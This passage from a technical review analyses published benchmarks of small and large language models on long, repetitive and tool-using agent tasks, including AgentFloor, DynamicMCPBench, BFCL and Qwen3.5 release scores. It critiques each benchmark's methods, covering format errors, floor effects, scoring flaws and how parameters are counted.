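Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, had far more data, about 200,000 prompts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. A constant, independent chance of error for each piece of output fitted badly. They propose instead that small inaccuracies build up across the whole input, and that the answer goes wrong once their combined size crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers,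 a noise rate r and the number q of different directions in which an error can push the output. When q is 2, it reduces to

$$\text{task success} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where c is the length of the task. Suppose r is such that success reaches 50% at 69 steps, as it does for a constant accuracy of 99%. At 35 steps this formula gives 93% success, while the geometric curve gives 70%. At 138 steps the order is reversed, with 16% against 25%. A researcher who tested the model only up to 35 steps and extended a geometric curve from there would greatly overestimate its success on longer tasks.

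The formula fitted most of the results well, though it failed completely on one task until Raju and Netrapalli changed the problem. Their findings don't rule out geometric decline for other models and tasks. Raju and Netrapalli used stronger models than Mittal did and let them think. In Mittal's study, the models that stayed near 100% before dropping were also strong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than Flash on every task, but Google has not published either model's size.

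### How a length test goes wrong

If the first step is hard for the small model, the test no longer isolates the effect of chain length. Llama-3.2-1B fails every two-step chain, so its row in Mittal's table shows only that the task is too hard for it. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite also struggles at two steps. Mittal's text describes eight of the nine models as scoring near the maximum at two steps, but the table supports this for only seven.

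Format errors can be mistaken for lost reliability. In 21% of Mittal's runs, at least one turn contained no action that the harness could read, and the share grew with length. Mittal left out three more small models because they followed the required format so badly, which also changes the comparison by size. Sinha and colleagues found format failure rates of around 10% for most models, with higher rates in smaller ones. Qwen3-8B's rate was unusually high because it often wrote its working, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total belonged. Sinha and colleagues counted this as an error, while Chapra and colleagues treat unreadable replies as missing data. Format errors should count as failures when choosing a model for a given harness, but are better reported separately in a study of execution, because a different parser might remove much of the gap between smaller and larger models.

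A long task can be trivial if every question has the same correct answer. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B" and asked whether the last statement was true. All seven models that answered without a reasoning stage, including the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, scored 100% on the longest chains. But the correct answer was always "True", so a model could have scored 100% by ignoring the rules and answering "True" every time. When the researchers added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, the same seven models scored zero or almost zero, mostly because they still answered "True". Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs a balance of different answers, and without one it can't show that small models carry out 128 steps reliably.

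Even with a varied answer key, a correct final answer can follow incorrect steps. Chapra and colleagues compared each model's written steps with the correct ones and found that 14.5% of correct answers came after an error. Among Claude's few correct answers on the alliance task, the share was 56%. A test that checks only the final answer would count these runs as successful execution.

The choice of which runs to count can change a horizon severalfold. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model with about 117 billion parameters, of which a little over 5 billion are active.

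The model produced the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that finished, or 62%. Another 71 runs never produced one. Many looped or stopped early, though some were development runs that the researchers aborted. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. Under the constant-accuracy baseline, a 62% success rate corresponds to a horizon of about 280 calls, and a 20% rate to about 85. The true horizon for this set-up is probably in between. When a second company served the same model, only two of 73 runs finished, and both were wrong. Pai and Xian attribute much of the difference to whether the serving software keeps the model's earlier reasoning in its context, so a low score on such a test can result from the software rather than the model's size.

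### What identical steps leave out

Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their running sum as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Calling it necessary seems too strong for agents with tools. Once a model makes a mistake in the running sum, the correct total appears nowhere in its context, and a model that has to answer immediately can hardly recalculate it. In Mia Li's booking, the flight numbers remain in the search results, so an agent that copies one wrongly can reread them or repeat the search. An agent with a calculator wouldn't have to keep the sum itself. A short horizon on the running sum therefore doesn't rule out a long one on bookings.

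Identical steps can also make a model look more reliable than it would be on real tasks. Serval's counter, which had made no errors in 8,000 steps, failed in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. Tool results often contain a lot of text the agent doesn't need. Real tasks also make the agent choose between actions, and several plans may be correct. Sinha and colleagues removed those choices on purpose, so their results can't show whether small models fall further behind when they have to decide which tool to call next.

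## Testing models on tool tasks that add new demands

Tool tasks that resemble real work include choices and rules that tests of identical steps leave out. If a small model falls behind on these tasks, the cause may be those added demands rather than the number of calls.

### Six levels of tool use

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) built *AgentFloor* to find out which parts of an agent's work need a frontier model and which a small model can do. It has eight simulated tools and 30 tasks, five at each of six levels.

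Instruction-following tasks need no tools. Single-call tasks need one call, and two-call chains need a second call that builds on the first. For example, searching for a flight would be a single-call task, and searching for a flight and then booking it would be a two-call chain. The next tasks need coordination over several steps, and the ones after that require the agent to combine several sources and recover when something goes wrong. The hardest tasks require planning and take 8 to 12 calls, all of which must respect the same constraints and a limit on the number of steps.

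In one planning task, the agent has to put together a bundle of purchases. The standard solution takes about eight calls, and the limit is ten steps. The agent must also submit its decision by calling `submit_decision`, and the run fails if it writes the right answer as ordinary text instead.

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters in 16,542 runs. Small models did well on the easier levels. Ministral-3 with 3 billion parameters completed 88% of its single-call runs, and Qwen3.5 with 2 billion completed 80% of its two-call runs, close to GPT-5's 82%. No model, including GPT-5, reached 60% on any of the three hardest levels.

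### A tie with GPT-5

The best open model overall was Google's gemma4:26b. The table gives its scores and GPT-5's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Level | gemma4:26b | GPT-5 | Paired difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 100% (100–100) | 80% (67–91) | +20.0 |
| Single call | 96% (92–99) | 98% (93–100) | +2.2 |
| Two-call chain | 72% (64–80) | 82% (71–93) | −8.9 |
| Multi-step coordination | 59% (50–68) | 51% (36–67) | +2.2 |
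| Several sources | 32% (24–40) | 42% (29–58) | −2.2 |
| Lasting constraints | 0% (0–0) | 10% (2–18) | −10.2 |

The paired differences use only matched runs of the same tasks, while the scores use every run, so subtracting one score from the other gives a slightly different figure. Over all 30 tasks, gemma4:26b leads by 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −4.0 to +5.1. Karmakar and Chatterjee had decided in advance to treat two models as equivalent if this interval stayed within ten points of zero, so the overall result counts as a tie.

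The tie depends on including instruction following, which involves no tools. On the other five levels, GPT-5 leads by an average of about 3.4 points. The two models are formally equivalent on single calls, but the next three levels have too few paired runs to establish either a tie or a lead.

GPT-5 clearly beat the best overall open model only on planning under lasting constraints, where its 10% score amounts to about five successful runs. Ministral-3 with 8 billion parameters scored 16% on the same tasks, although the two models' intervals overlap. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reserving frontier models for long-horizon planning, but these results only weakly support this.

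The name gemma4:26b also overstates how many parameters the model uses at once. Google's model card on Hugging Face lists 25.2 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active ones, so by active count it is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models in the test. In the name gemma4:e4b, the "E" stands for "effective" parameters, a count that leaves out some large look-up tables, according to Ollama, whose software ran the open models. Plotting AgentFloor's scores against the sizes in the model names therefore mixes different ways of counting parameters.

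### How far a 3-billion-parameter model falls behind

IBM's granite4, with 3 billion parameters, beats GPT-5 by four points on instruction following. It trails on every level that involves tools.

| Level | granite4:3b | GPT-5 | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 80% | 98% | 18 | 2.5 |
| Two-call chain | 56% | 82% | 26 | 1.3 |
| Multi-step coordination | 16% | 51% | 35 | 1.7 |
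| Several sources | 4% | 42% | 38 | 2.9 |
| Lasting constraints | 0% | 10% | 10 | none |

In percentage points, the gap grows over the first four rows and then drops to 10. The drop is a floor effect, meaning that scores near zero leave little room for differences. GPT-5 succeeds in only one planning run in ten, so no model can trail it by more than 10 points there. Comparing only single calls with planning would show the gap almost halving, even though granite4 fails every planning run.

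On the log-odds scale, the gap halves between single calls and two-call chains, then grows. The gap at the fifth level can't be calculated because a score of 0% has no finite log-odds. The initial drop depends on very few failures, since GPT-5's 98% on single calls comes from one failure in about 45 runs. With two more failures, GPT-5 would have scored 93%, the gap on single calls would have been about 1.25, and the gap would have grown from each level to the next.

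Repetition alone would also have widened the gap in percentage points. If a two-call chain were no harder than two separate calls, GPT-5 would succeed 96% of the time and granite4 64%, a gap of 32 points. The measured gap is 26 points. Both models do worse than this baseline, so the chains require something that single calls don't, such as using the first result correctly in the second call. GPT-5 loses about one in seven of its expected successes to this extra demand and granite4 about one in eight, so the smaller model is not hurt proportionally more.

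The same calculation for eight calls gives 85% for GPT-5 and 17% for granite4, but the models scored 10% and 0% on the planning tasks. The number of calls accounts for so little of GPT-5's failures that most of the difficulty must come from the tasks' other demands.

### What five tasks per level can establish

With five tasks on a level, each task is worth 20 points. A model can lose that much by misreading one instruction the same way every time, and gemma4:26b's entire lead on instruction following is 20 points.

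Repeating the tasks helps less than the number of runs suggests. Each open model made 125 runs per level, but among the 15 open models that completed any task, 79 of the 90 scores are multiples of four percentage points, which equals five of the 125 runs. Scores would cluster like this if runs came in groups of five that nearly always passed or failed together. If so, 125 runs provide about as much information as 25 independent runs, and the published intervals for the open models are too narrow.

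GPT-5 is also the only frontier model with enough runs for the main comparison, and newer models have overtaken it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a later benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, cites OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models. A tie with GPT-5 in May 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how far small models are from the frontier at the end of the year.

### Larger models with lower scores

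In some of AgentFloor's results, a smaller model beat a larger one by far more than one task. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral-3 scored 24% on single calls, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 84%. The larger model did worse on every level. Trouble formatting tool calls can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model also trailed on instruction following, 49% to 75%, which involved no tools.

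For Mistral-Small-3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, format is the more likely cause. It scored 96% on instruction following and 93% on single calls, but 16% on two-call chains. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that its template for tool calls did not fit the harness. If so, the drop from 93% to 16% does not show that the model cannot connect two calls.

Nemotron-3-Nano, with 4 billion parameters, scored highest of any open model on tasks with several sources. This is weaker evidence than the Ministral result, because Nemotron's lead over gemma4:26b was only 36% to 32%, and the intervals overlap.

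The age of a model can matter more than its size. Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters beat the older Qwen3 with 32 billion on two-call chains (80% to 72%), coordination (40% to 36%) and tasks with several sources (32% to 9%). Among the five Qwen3 models, single-call scores rose with size, from 44% at 0.6 billion parameters to 96% at 32 billion. All five scored below 10% on tasks with several sources, and this floor effect hid the order by size.

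*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark with tasks from real services, gives similar results. It tested 24 models on 750 tasks that draw on 121 servers, which offer tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. One task is to find the latest stock information, quarterly earnings and a year of prices for Apple, Microsoft and Google. The scorer checks whether the agent's calls produced the required effects and ignores the wording of the final answer. A model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in all three attempts.

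Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters solved 27% of the tasks, more than any model with 7 or 8 billion. The four models with 8 billion parameters solved between 13% and 22%. One of them, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, had beaten Qwen3-8B by 29 points on the Berkeley leaderboard's conversation tasks. On these tasks it scored 19.5%, slightly below Qwen3-8B's 22.1%, so its special training for tool calls may not carry over to other kinds of tool tasks.

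Size still helped somewhat. The two largest models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion total parameters and Gemma 4 with 31 billion, scored 48.5% and 42.5%, far ahead of the others. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that size predicts performance only coarsely and that training and architecture matter more. But the comparison mixes model generations, which favours the newer small models. Within one generation, Qwen2.5, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.1% and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.9%.

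Averaged over all 24 models, success fell from 39% on chains of one or two tools to 23% on chains of three or four and 13% on longer ones. This average doesn't show whether small models lost more than large ones. Some of the decline may come from the scoring. People who checked the best locally run model's runs would have passed 230 of the 461 that the scorer failed. If each required effect adds some risk that the scorer wrongly fails a run, wrongful failures will be more common on tasks with more required effects.

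The researchers also added a demand without changing the tasks. In the main test, they gave each agent the tools it needed plus eight distractors. When agents had to find those tools in the full catalogue of 1,168, success fell by 16 to 23 points and the differences between models shrank sharply. A harder test can therefore make models look more alike, even though the stronger ones are still better at the original task.

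### Different failures behind similar scores

GPT-5 and gemma4:26b both do badly on AgentFloor's planning tasks, but they go wrong in different ways.

| Outcome on planning tasks | GPT-5 | gemma4:26b |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 0% |
| Stopped early | 39% | 23% |
| Wrote a plan but did not carry it out | 24% | 0% |
| Ran out of steps | 8% | 41% |
| Called a tool that does not exist | 0% | 36% |
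| Other | 18% | 0% |

GPT-5 mostly stopped too soon. It ran out of steps only on the purchasing task, where the limit is tight. gemma4:26b usually kept going until it reached the limit or invented a tool. More steps would do little for a model that stops early and might only give gemma4:26b more chances to invent tools. Karmakar and Chatterjee varied the prompts, step limits and thinking, and found no change that helped every model. They also note that stopping early may be a response to the prompt rather than a limit of ability, in which case GPT-5's 10% understates what it can do.

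Weak and strong models also failed differently in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which sorts failures into five levels, from basic tool use up to common-sense reasoning. Asked to find customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tiers with outstanding high-priority support tickets, GPT-4o found the right customers but entered "high" as the ticket's status, although the tool had a separate argument for priority. Weaker models failed mostly at tool use and planning, while the strongest failed mostly at working out what the context implied.

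We can't tell from these failure counts whether the weaker models were better or worse at common sense, because they rarely got far enough for it to matter. For the same reason, we can't tell from gemma4:26b's invented tools how well it would have kept to the constraints if the harness had rejected calls to them and listed the real tools.

### Changing length and difficulty separately

AgentFloor's planning tasks are longer and more constrained than its single calls, so either difference could lower scores. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) controls length and constraints separately. In one of its six settings, the agent fills the blank slots in a timetable of five days with seven slots each. Each blank has 25 candidate courses, one of which is correct.

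In one example, the course for a blank slot must have a difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460. Of the 24 wrong candidates, 17 break a rule for that slot, and the agent can rule them out without looking at anything else. The other seven are decoys, which fit the slot but make the whole timetable break a rule, such as the limit of 10,895 on its total price. Adding blanks makes the task longer, and adding decoys makes it depend more on the lasting constraints.

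With no decoys, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of blanks. When Yang and colleagues kept the number of blanks at 15 and added more and more decoys, the scores of Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters all fell. Lasting constraints therefore make a task harder even when the number of choices stays the same.

Larger Qwen3.5 models clearly score higher on this benchmark. The models that use all their parameters had the following average scores across all lengths and numbers of decoys.

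| Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.6% |
| 2 billion | 3.4% |
| 4 billion | 36.1% |
| 9 billion | 46.0% |
| 27 billion | 74.7% |

A mixture-of-experts model from the same family, with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, scored 69.1%. That is close to the 27-billion-parameter model's score and almost twice the 4-billion-parameter model's. Total size seems to predict scores on this kind of planning better than active size does, at least within this family.

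Across model families, larger models again do not always score higher. GLM-4.7, with 358 billion parameters, scored 46.9%, about the same as Qwen3.5 with 9 billion. Three MiniMax models scored 44.1%, 57.1% and 58.6%, but all three have 229 billion parameters, so something other than size must explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite them as evidence that scores rise with size.

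The averages don't show whether the gap between models in the same family widens as tasks get longer. The 0.8-billion-parameter model scored near zero at almost every setting, so even the short tasks were too hard for it. The 4-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter models are more useful here, but each combination of length and decoys has only six tasks, one per setting. A researcher could test this more fairly by running many more tasks, all without decoys, and comparing each model's score on the long ones with the score predicted from its result on a single blank.

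## Comparing sizes of one model family on published benchmarks

Comparing models of different sizes from one developer's family isolates the effect of size much better than comparing models from different developers. Developers usually publish benchmark scores with each release, so anyone can compare models within a family without running them.

### What siblings share and how they differ

The Qwen3.5 family, whose first model came out in February 2026, covers the widest range of sizes. According to Qwen, Alibaba's model team, the versions with 4 and 27 billion parameters use the same vocabulary, accept the same length of input and repeat the same pattern of layers. The larger model has 64 layers instead of 32, and each layer is twice as wide. The family's three largest models are mixtures of experts, so they differ from the smaller ones in architecture as well as size.

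Models in the same family may also differ in how they were trained. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation, and the small model can pick up habits of tool use that it might not have learned alone. Developers may also put more effort into training one size than another. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.5*, attributes most of the improvement over Qwen3 in the later stages of training to a large expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The announcement does not break this effort down by model size.

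Thinking can also affect models in the same family differently. *Qwen3.5-0.8B*, a copy of Qwen's model card posted by noizu, provides the scores for the two smallest models. It warns that the 0.8-billion-parameter model is more prone than others in the family to endless loops of thinking. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four possible answers each, this model scored 11.9% with thinking. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model probably often gave no answer. It also followed instructions better without thinking, scoring 52.1%, compared with 44.0% with thinking. Its agent scores all come from runs with thinking, so they may understate what a model of that size can do.

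### What the Berkeley leaderboard's overall score measures

Release tables usually report tool use as one score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The leaderboard began with single calls, but these now make up a small part of the score. In version 4, agentic tasks, which involve searching the web and using a memory store, count for 40%, conversations for 30%, and three other parts for 10% each, according to *bfcl v4* in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing tool.

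Two of the 10% parts check the structure of calls written in a single reply, one with functions curated by experts and the other with functions contributed by users. Both include requests that need several independent calls at once, so they don't test only single calls. The remaining part tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when none fits the request.

The leaderboard scores conversations by their effects. EvalScope's *bfcl v3* lists standard conversations, some that leave out a function or detail the model needs, and others that add a lot of extra text.

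LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, which copies results from the official leaderboard, gives the scores by category as of April 2026. The 20% weights for search and memory follow from the published totals.

| Part | Weight | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to curated functions | 10% | 88.8 | 90.3 | 68.0 | 81.9 |
| Calls to user-contributed functions | 10% | 82.0 | 78.7 | 59.4 | 70.4 |
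| Requests that need no call | 10% | 76.4 | 78.9 | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Conversations | 30% | 47.9 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 28.1 |
| Web search | 20% | 21.5 | 50.5 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Memory | 20% | 26.7 | 19.4 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| Overall | | 48.7 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 |

The larger Qwen3 model leads by 3.4 points overall because of web search, where its 29-point lead adds 5.8 points to its total. The overall scores alone don't show that it trails on conversations and memory.

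The two OpenAI models do not follow the expected pattern. GPT-5-nano is the smallest version of GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 is a later and presumably much larger model. GPT-5-nano trails by 11 to 14 points on calls in a single reply but leads by 6 points on conversations. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI has not published either model's size and the table does not list how much reasoning each model was allowed.

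Test settings can reverse the order of two models in the same family. Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4*, a collection of published results, lists scores from runs without thinking. Qwen3-235B-A22B beats Qwen3-32B in these runs on all four kinds of conversation, by 21 points on conversations with extra text and by 4.5 to 8 points on the other three. The smaller model, Qwen3-32B, is ahead by 3 points on average on the official leaderboard.

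A change in training, rather than size, probably explains much of the 21-point gap on long inputs between Qwen3-32B and the 235-billion-parameter model, which belongs to a later release. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same later release, is smaller than both. It beats Qwen3-32B by 12.5 points on conversations with extra text but is slightly worse on standard ones.

### Qwen3.5 from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters

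The Qwen3.5 results cover a much wider range of sizes. Qwen published the scores for the 27-, 35- and 122-billion-parameter models together, and the scores for the 397-billion-parameter model come from Alibaba Cloud's announcement. TAU2-Bench simulates customer service, VITA-Bench covers everyday services such as food delivery and travel booking, and DeepPlanning tests whether models can produce travel and shopping plans that satisfy constraints on the whole plan.

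| Parameters | BFCL-V4 | TAU2-Bench | VITA-Bench | DeepPlanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 25.3 | 11.6 | – | – |
| 2 billion | 43.6 | 48.8 | – | – |
| 4 billion | 50.3 | 79.9 | 22.0 | 17.6 |
| 9 billion | 66.1 | 79.1 | 29.8 | 18.0 |
| 27 billion | 68.5 | 79.0 | 41.9 | 22.6 |
| 35 billion (3 billion active) | 67.3 | 81.2 | 31.9 | 22.8 |
| 122 billion (10 billion active) | 72.2 | 79.5 | 33.6 | 24.1 |
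| 397 billion (17 billion active) | 72.9 | 86.7 | 49.7 | 34.3 |

Qwen models' scores on TAU2-Bench rise steeply with size up to 4 billion parameters, then stay near 80% up to 122 billion. The test leaves room for higher scores, since the 397-billion-parameter model scored 86.7% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 91.6%. Perhaps Qwen's training brought the mid-sized models to about the same level on this kind of conversation.

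On the Berkeley leaderboard, the 9-billion-parameter model scores 16 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter model, and most of that gap must come from the longer tasks. If the smaller model scored 80% on the three parts worth 10% each, which would be typical of models on the leaderboard, perfect scores on those parts would add only 6 points to its total. At least 10 points would then have to come from conversations, web search and memory. The two models tie on TAU2-Bench, so long conversations in general are unlikely to explain the gap, but web search plausibly could.

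Scores on VITA-Bench and DeepPlanning still differ among the larger models. The VITA-Bench score almost doubles between 4 and 27 billion parameters. On DeepPlanning, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models are nearly tied, and the largest model scores almost twice as high as either. A buyer who compared the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models only on TAU2-Bench and DeepPlanning would see no reason to pay for the larger one.

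But a low score on a hard test does not always mean that a model is too small. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 23.3% on DeepPlanning, about the same as Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2, another leading model, scored 44.6%. That 21-point gap is wider than the 17 points between Qwen's 4- and 397-billion-parameter models.

The mixture-of-experts models give conflicting evidence about which parameter count matters, active or total. On VITA-Bench, the models with 3 and 10 billion active parameters score only slightly higher than the 9-billion-parameter model and far below the 27-billion-parameter one, as their active counts would suggest. On DeepPlanning, they match or slightly beat the 27-billion-parameter model, which fits their total counts better.

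Better training can bring a small model level with a much larger, older one, or ahead of it, but only on some benchmarks. The July 2025 version of Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.2% on TAU2-Bench. Its Qwen3.5 successor of the same size scored 79.9%, 21 points more than Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has almost sixty times as many parameters. The successor ties with that larger model on DeepPlanning but trails it by 4.5 points on the Berkeley leaderboard and by almost 10 on VITA-Bench.

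Qwen measured all of these scores itself, and scores from other sources can differ substantially. Qwen reports 63.1% for GPT-5.2 on the Berkeley leaderboard, while the official figure is 55.9%. For Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen's model card lists 39.9%, while Wizwand's *Tool Use & Coding on BFCL V4* lists 44.9%. That 5-point difference is almost as large as the gap in the same Wizwand table between Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model (42.2%) and its 32-billion-parameter model (47.9%). Scores for models in the same family are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of tests.

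### How much single calls separate siblings

Qwen has not published separate single-call scores for Qwen3.5, but there are results for Qwen3. In *GENESISFUNC*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the leaderboard's tasks that require calls in a single reply. Accuracy rose steadily with size.

The 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter model, with 89.9% against 88.6% on curated functions and 81.1% against 77.8% on user-contributed ones. Both scored 95.0% when they had to choose one curated function out of two to four.

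The same two models are much further apart on longer tasks. Wizwand's *Tool Use on TAU-2 & BFCL-V4 Multi-turn* lists their average scores across the two conversation tests as 23.8% and 36%, a gap of about 12 points.

The constant-accuracy baseline gives a rough idea of how much of this gap repetition could explain. Repetition alone would leave the ratio between the logarithms of the two models' success rates unchanged. That ratio is 1.14 for curated functions and 1.20 for user-contributed ones. If the 8-billion-parameter model succeeds on 23.8% of long tasks, the baseline predicts that the larger model will succeed on 28% to 30%, so repetition would explain about half of the gap or less.

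This calculation depends heavily on the accuracy of the single-call scores. If the checker wrongly rejected about 7% of both models' calls to curated functions, the true ratio would be about 1.4, and repetition would explain the whole gap. Agarwal and colleagues found a smaller effect when they corrected the checker on similar problems. The extra gap could also come from other demands of the conversation tests, such as following a company's policy, even if accuracy doesn't fall over the sequence.

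Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B appear to differ much more on single calls, but part of the difference comes from inconsistent averaging. Xu and colleagues report 60.0% for the 8B model on user-contributed functions and 76.9% for the 70B model. The 8B figure is a plain average of four categories, two of which together contain only a few dozen problems, while the 70B figure weights every problem equally. With every problem weighted equally, the 8B model scores about 71%, which reduces the gap from 17 points to 6.

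The same inconsistency favours the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Xu and colleagues retrained on their own data. Its published score on user-contributed functions is 83.8%, nearly 3 points above Qwen3-32B's, but counting every problem equally would reduce its lead to about 1 point. Its training data also included functions from the leaderboard, so its high score may not carry over fully to unfamiliar tools. Still, it improved by about 9 points on one outside test and 8 on another.

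### Failing to act and misreading images

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) at Apple tested five Qwen3.5 models in one harness, so the comparison doesn't depend on Qwen's own measurements. They gave agents 258 tasks that combine images, a simulated user and 511 tools. Each task has three to six images and two to five rounds of conversation. In one task, the agent reads numbers from pictures of products, works out how many to buy, and adjusts the shopping cart when the user changes the plan. A second model judges each run, which succeeds only if it meets all five criteria.

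Success rose from 11.6% at 4 billion parameters to 19.0% at 9 billion and 34.9% at 27 billion. The model with 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters scored 35.3%, completing one more task than the 27-billion-parameter model. The model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters scored 26.0%, about halfway between the scores of the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models.

Ma and colleagues conclude that small models fail at deciding what to do, while large ones fail at reading images. They report that in 51% of the 4-billion-parameter model's failures, the agent never completed the main action because it skipped steps, could not find what it needed or got stuck in a loop. These task failures made up only 30% of failures at 27 billion parameters, where 51% were factual errors, in which the agent completed the right steps with wrong information from an image.

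Those percentages are shares of failures, and the smaller model failed much more often, so converting them to shares of all 258 tasks changes the comparison.

| Outcome | 4 billion | 27 billion | 397 billion | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 12% | 35% | 35% | 49% |
| Task failure | 45% | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Other failures | 43% | 46% | 44% | 39% |

(Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

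The share of other failures, mostly factual errors in the larger models, barely changes with model size. This share is a poor measure of how well a model reads images, because larger models complete the main action more often and so have more chances to get a detail wrong. Among runs that avoided a task failure, the 4-billion-parameter model fully succeeded in about 21% and the 27-billion-parameter model in about 43%, so the larger model is better at getting the details right as well as at carrying out the steps.

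Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the causes from the judge's ratings and did not test them by removing the images. The judge was also stricter than human experts. It passed 34 of 100 sampled runs, while a majority of the experts passed 44.

Success was almost 20 points lower when all the images arrived at the start of the conversation than when they arrived over the course of it. When the images all came at the start, agents had to refer back to them after dozens of tool exchanges. Receiving several images at once may also be harder, so distance in the transcript may not explain the whole difference.

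### Task duration and the kind of work

Khanal and colleagues measured how each model's success changes with the length of the task, which neither the release tables nor Apple's results show. They grouped 396 tasks by how long a person would need, and ran ten open models three times per task in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. The models come from several families, but two pairs are close enough to compare. One pair is two Llama models from successive versions, and the other is two Qwen3 models with similar total parameter counts but very different numbers of active parameters. The table gives success rates in the simpler harness, which has no added memory.

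| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B (3 billion active) | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% |

The gap between the Llama models is 49 points on the shortest tasks and is no wider on longer ones. The smaller model fails three quarters of the shortest tasks, so its success rate has little room to fall on longer ones. The ratio of logarithms is also highest on the shortest tasks, so the results show no sign of an extra penalty for length.

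The Qwen3 models are only 5 points apart on the shortest tasks, but 22 points apart on tasks that take 30 to 120 minutes. The ratio of the logarithms of their success rates rises from 1.3 to about 1.9, then falls to 1.6. This suggests that the model with fewer active parameters loses more on long tasks than repetition would predict. However, each success rate on the shortest tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the starting ratio is very uncertain. A second table of the same study's results also differs by up to 5 points for some models.

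Duration matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Khanal and colleagues measured this with a score that gives credit for partly completed tasks, averaged over all ten models.

| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Document tasks were the hardest short tasks but the easiest long tasks. They often need far fewer tool calls than software tasks that take a person equally long, so the number of calls may explain part of the difference. A benchmark of mostly document tasks would show almost no effect of task duration, even for models that struggle with long programming tasks.

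Some of the decline also begins too early for accumulated errors to explain it. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete a single subtask in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that agents persist in their mistakes. Another explanation is that long tasks are harder from the start because they have more files to read and a more complicated goal. The study's test harness also stops a run once its input reaches 120,000 tokens (pieces of text), or when the agent repeats the same call three times within six steps. An agent that reads many large files could reach the token limit before finishing its first subtask.

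## Testing long exchanges with a user

A conversation also makes a task longer, but its extra turns bring new difficulties. As in Mia Li's booking, the agent may have to ask for missing details, apply the company's rules and adjust when the user changes plans. A small model could fail at any of this even if its individual tool calls were as reliable as a large model's. In most tests a second language model plays the user, and it can make mistakes too.

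### What rules and users add

Yao and colleagues measured the effect of rules in τ-bench, their 2024 benchmark, by running agents without the company's policy. On airline tasks, GPT-4o's success fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 22.4 points to 1.2. On shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, removing the policy lowered each model's success by about 5 points and barely changed the gap. A wide gap on airline conversations can therefore reflect differences in how well models apply written rules, regardless of the number of calls.

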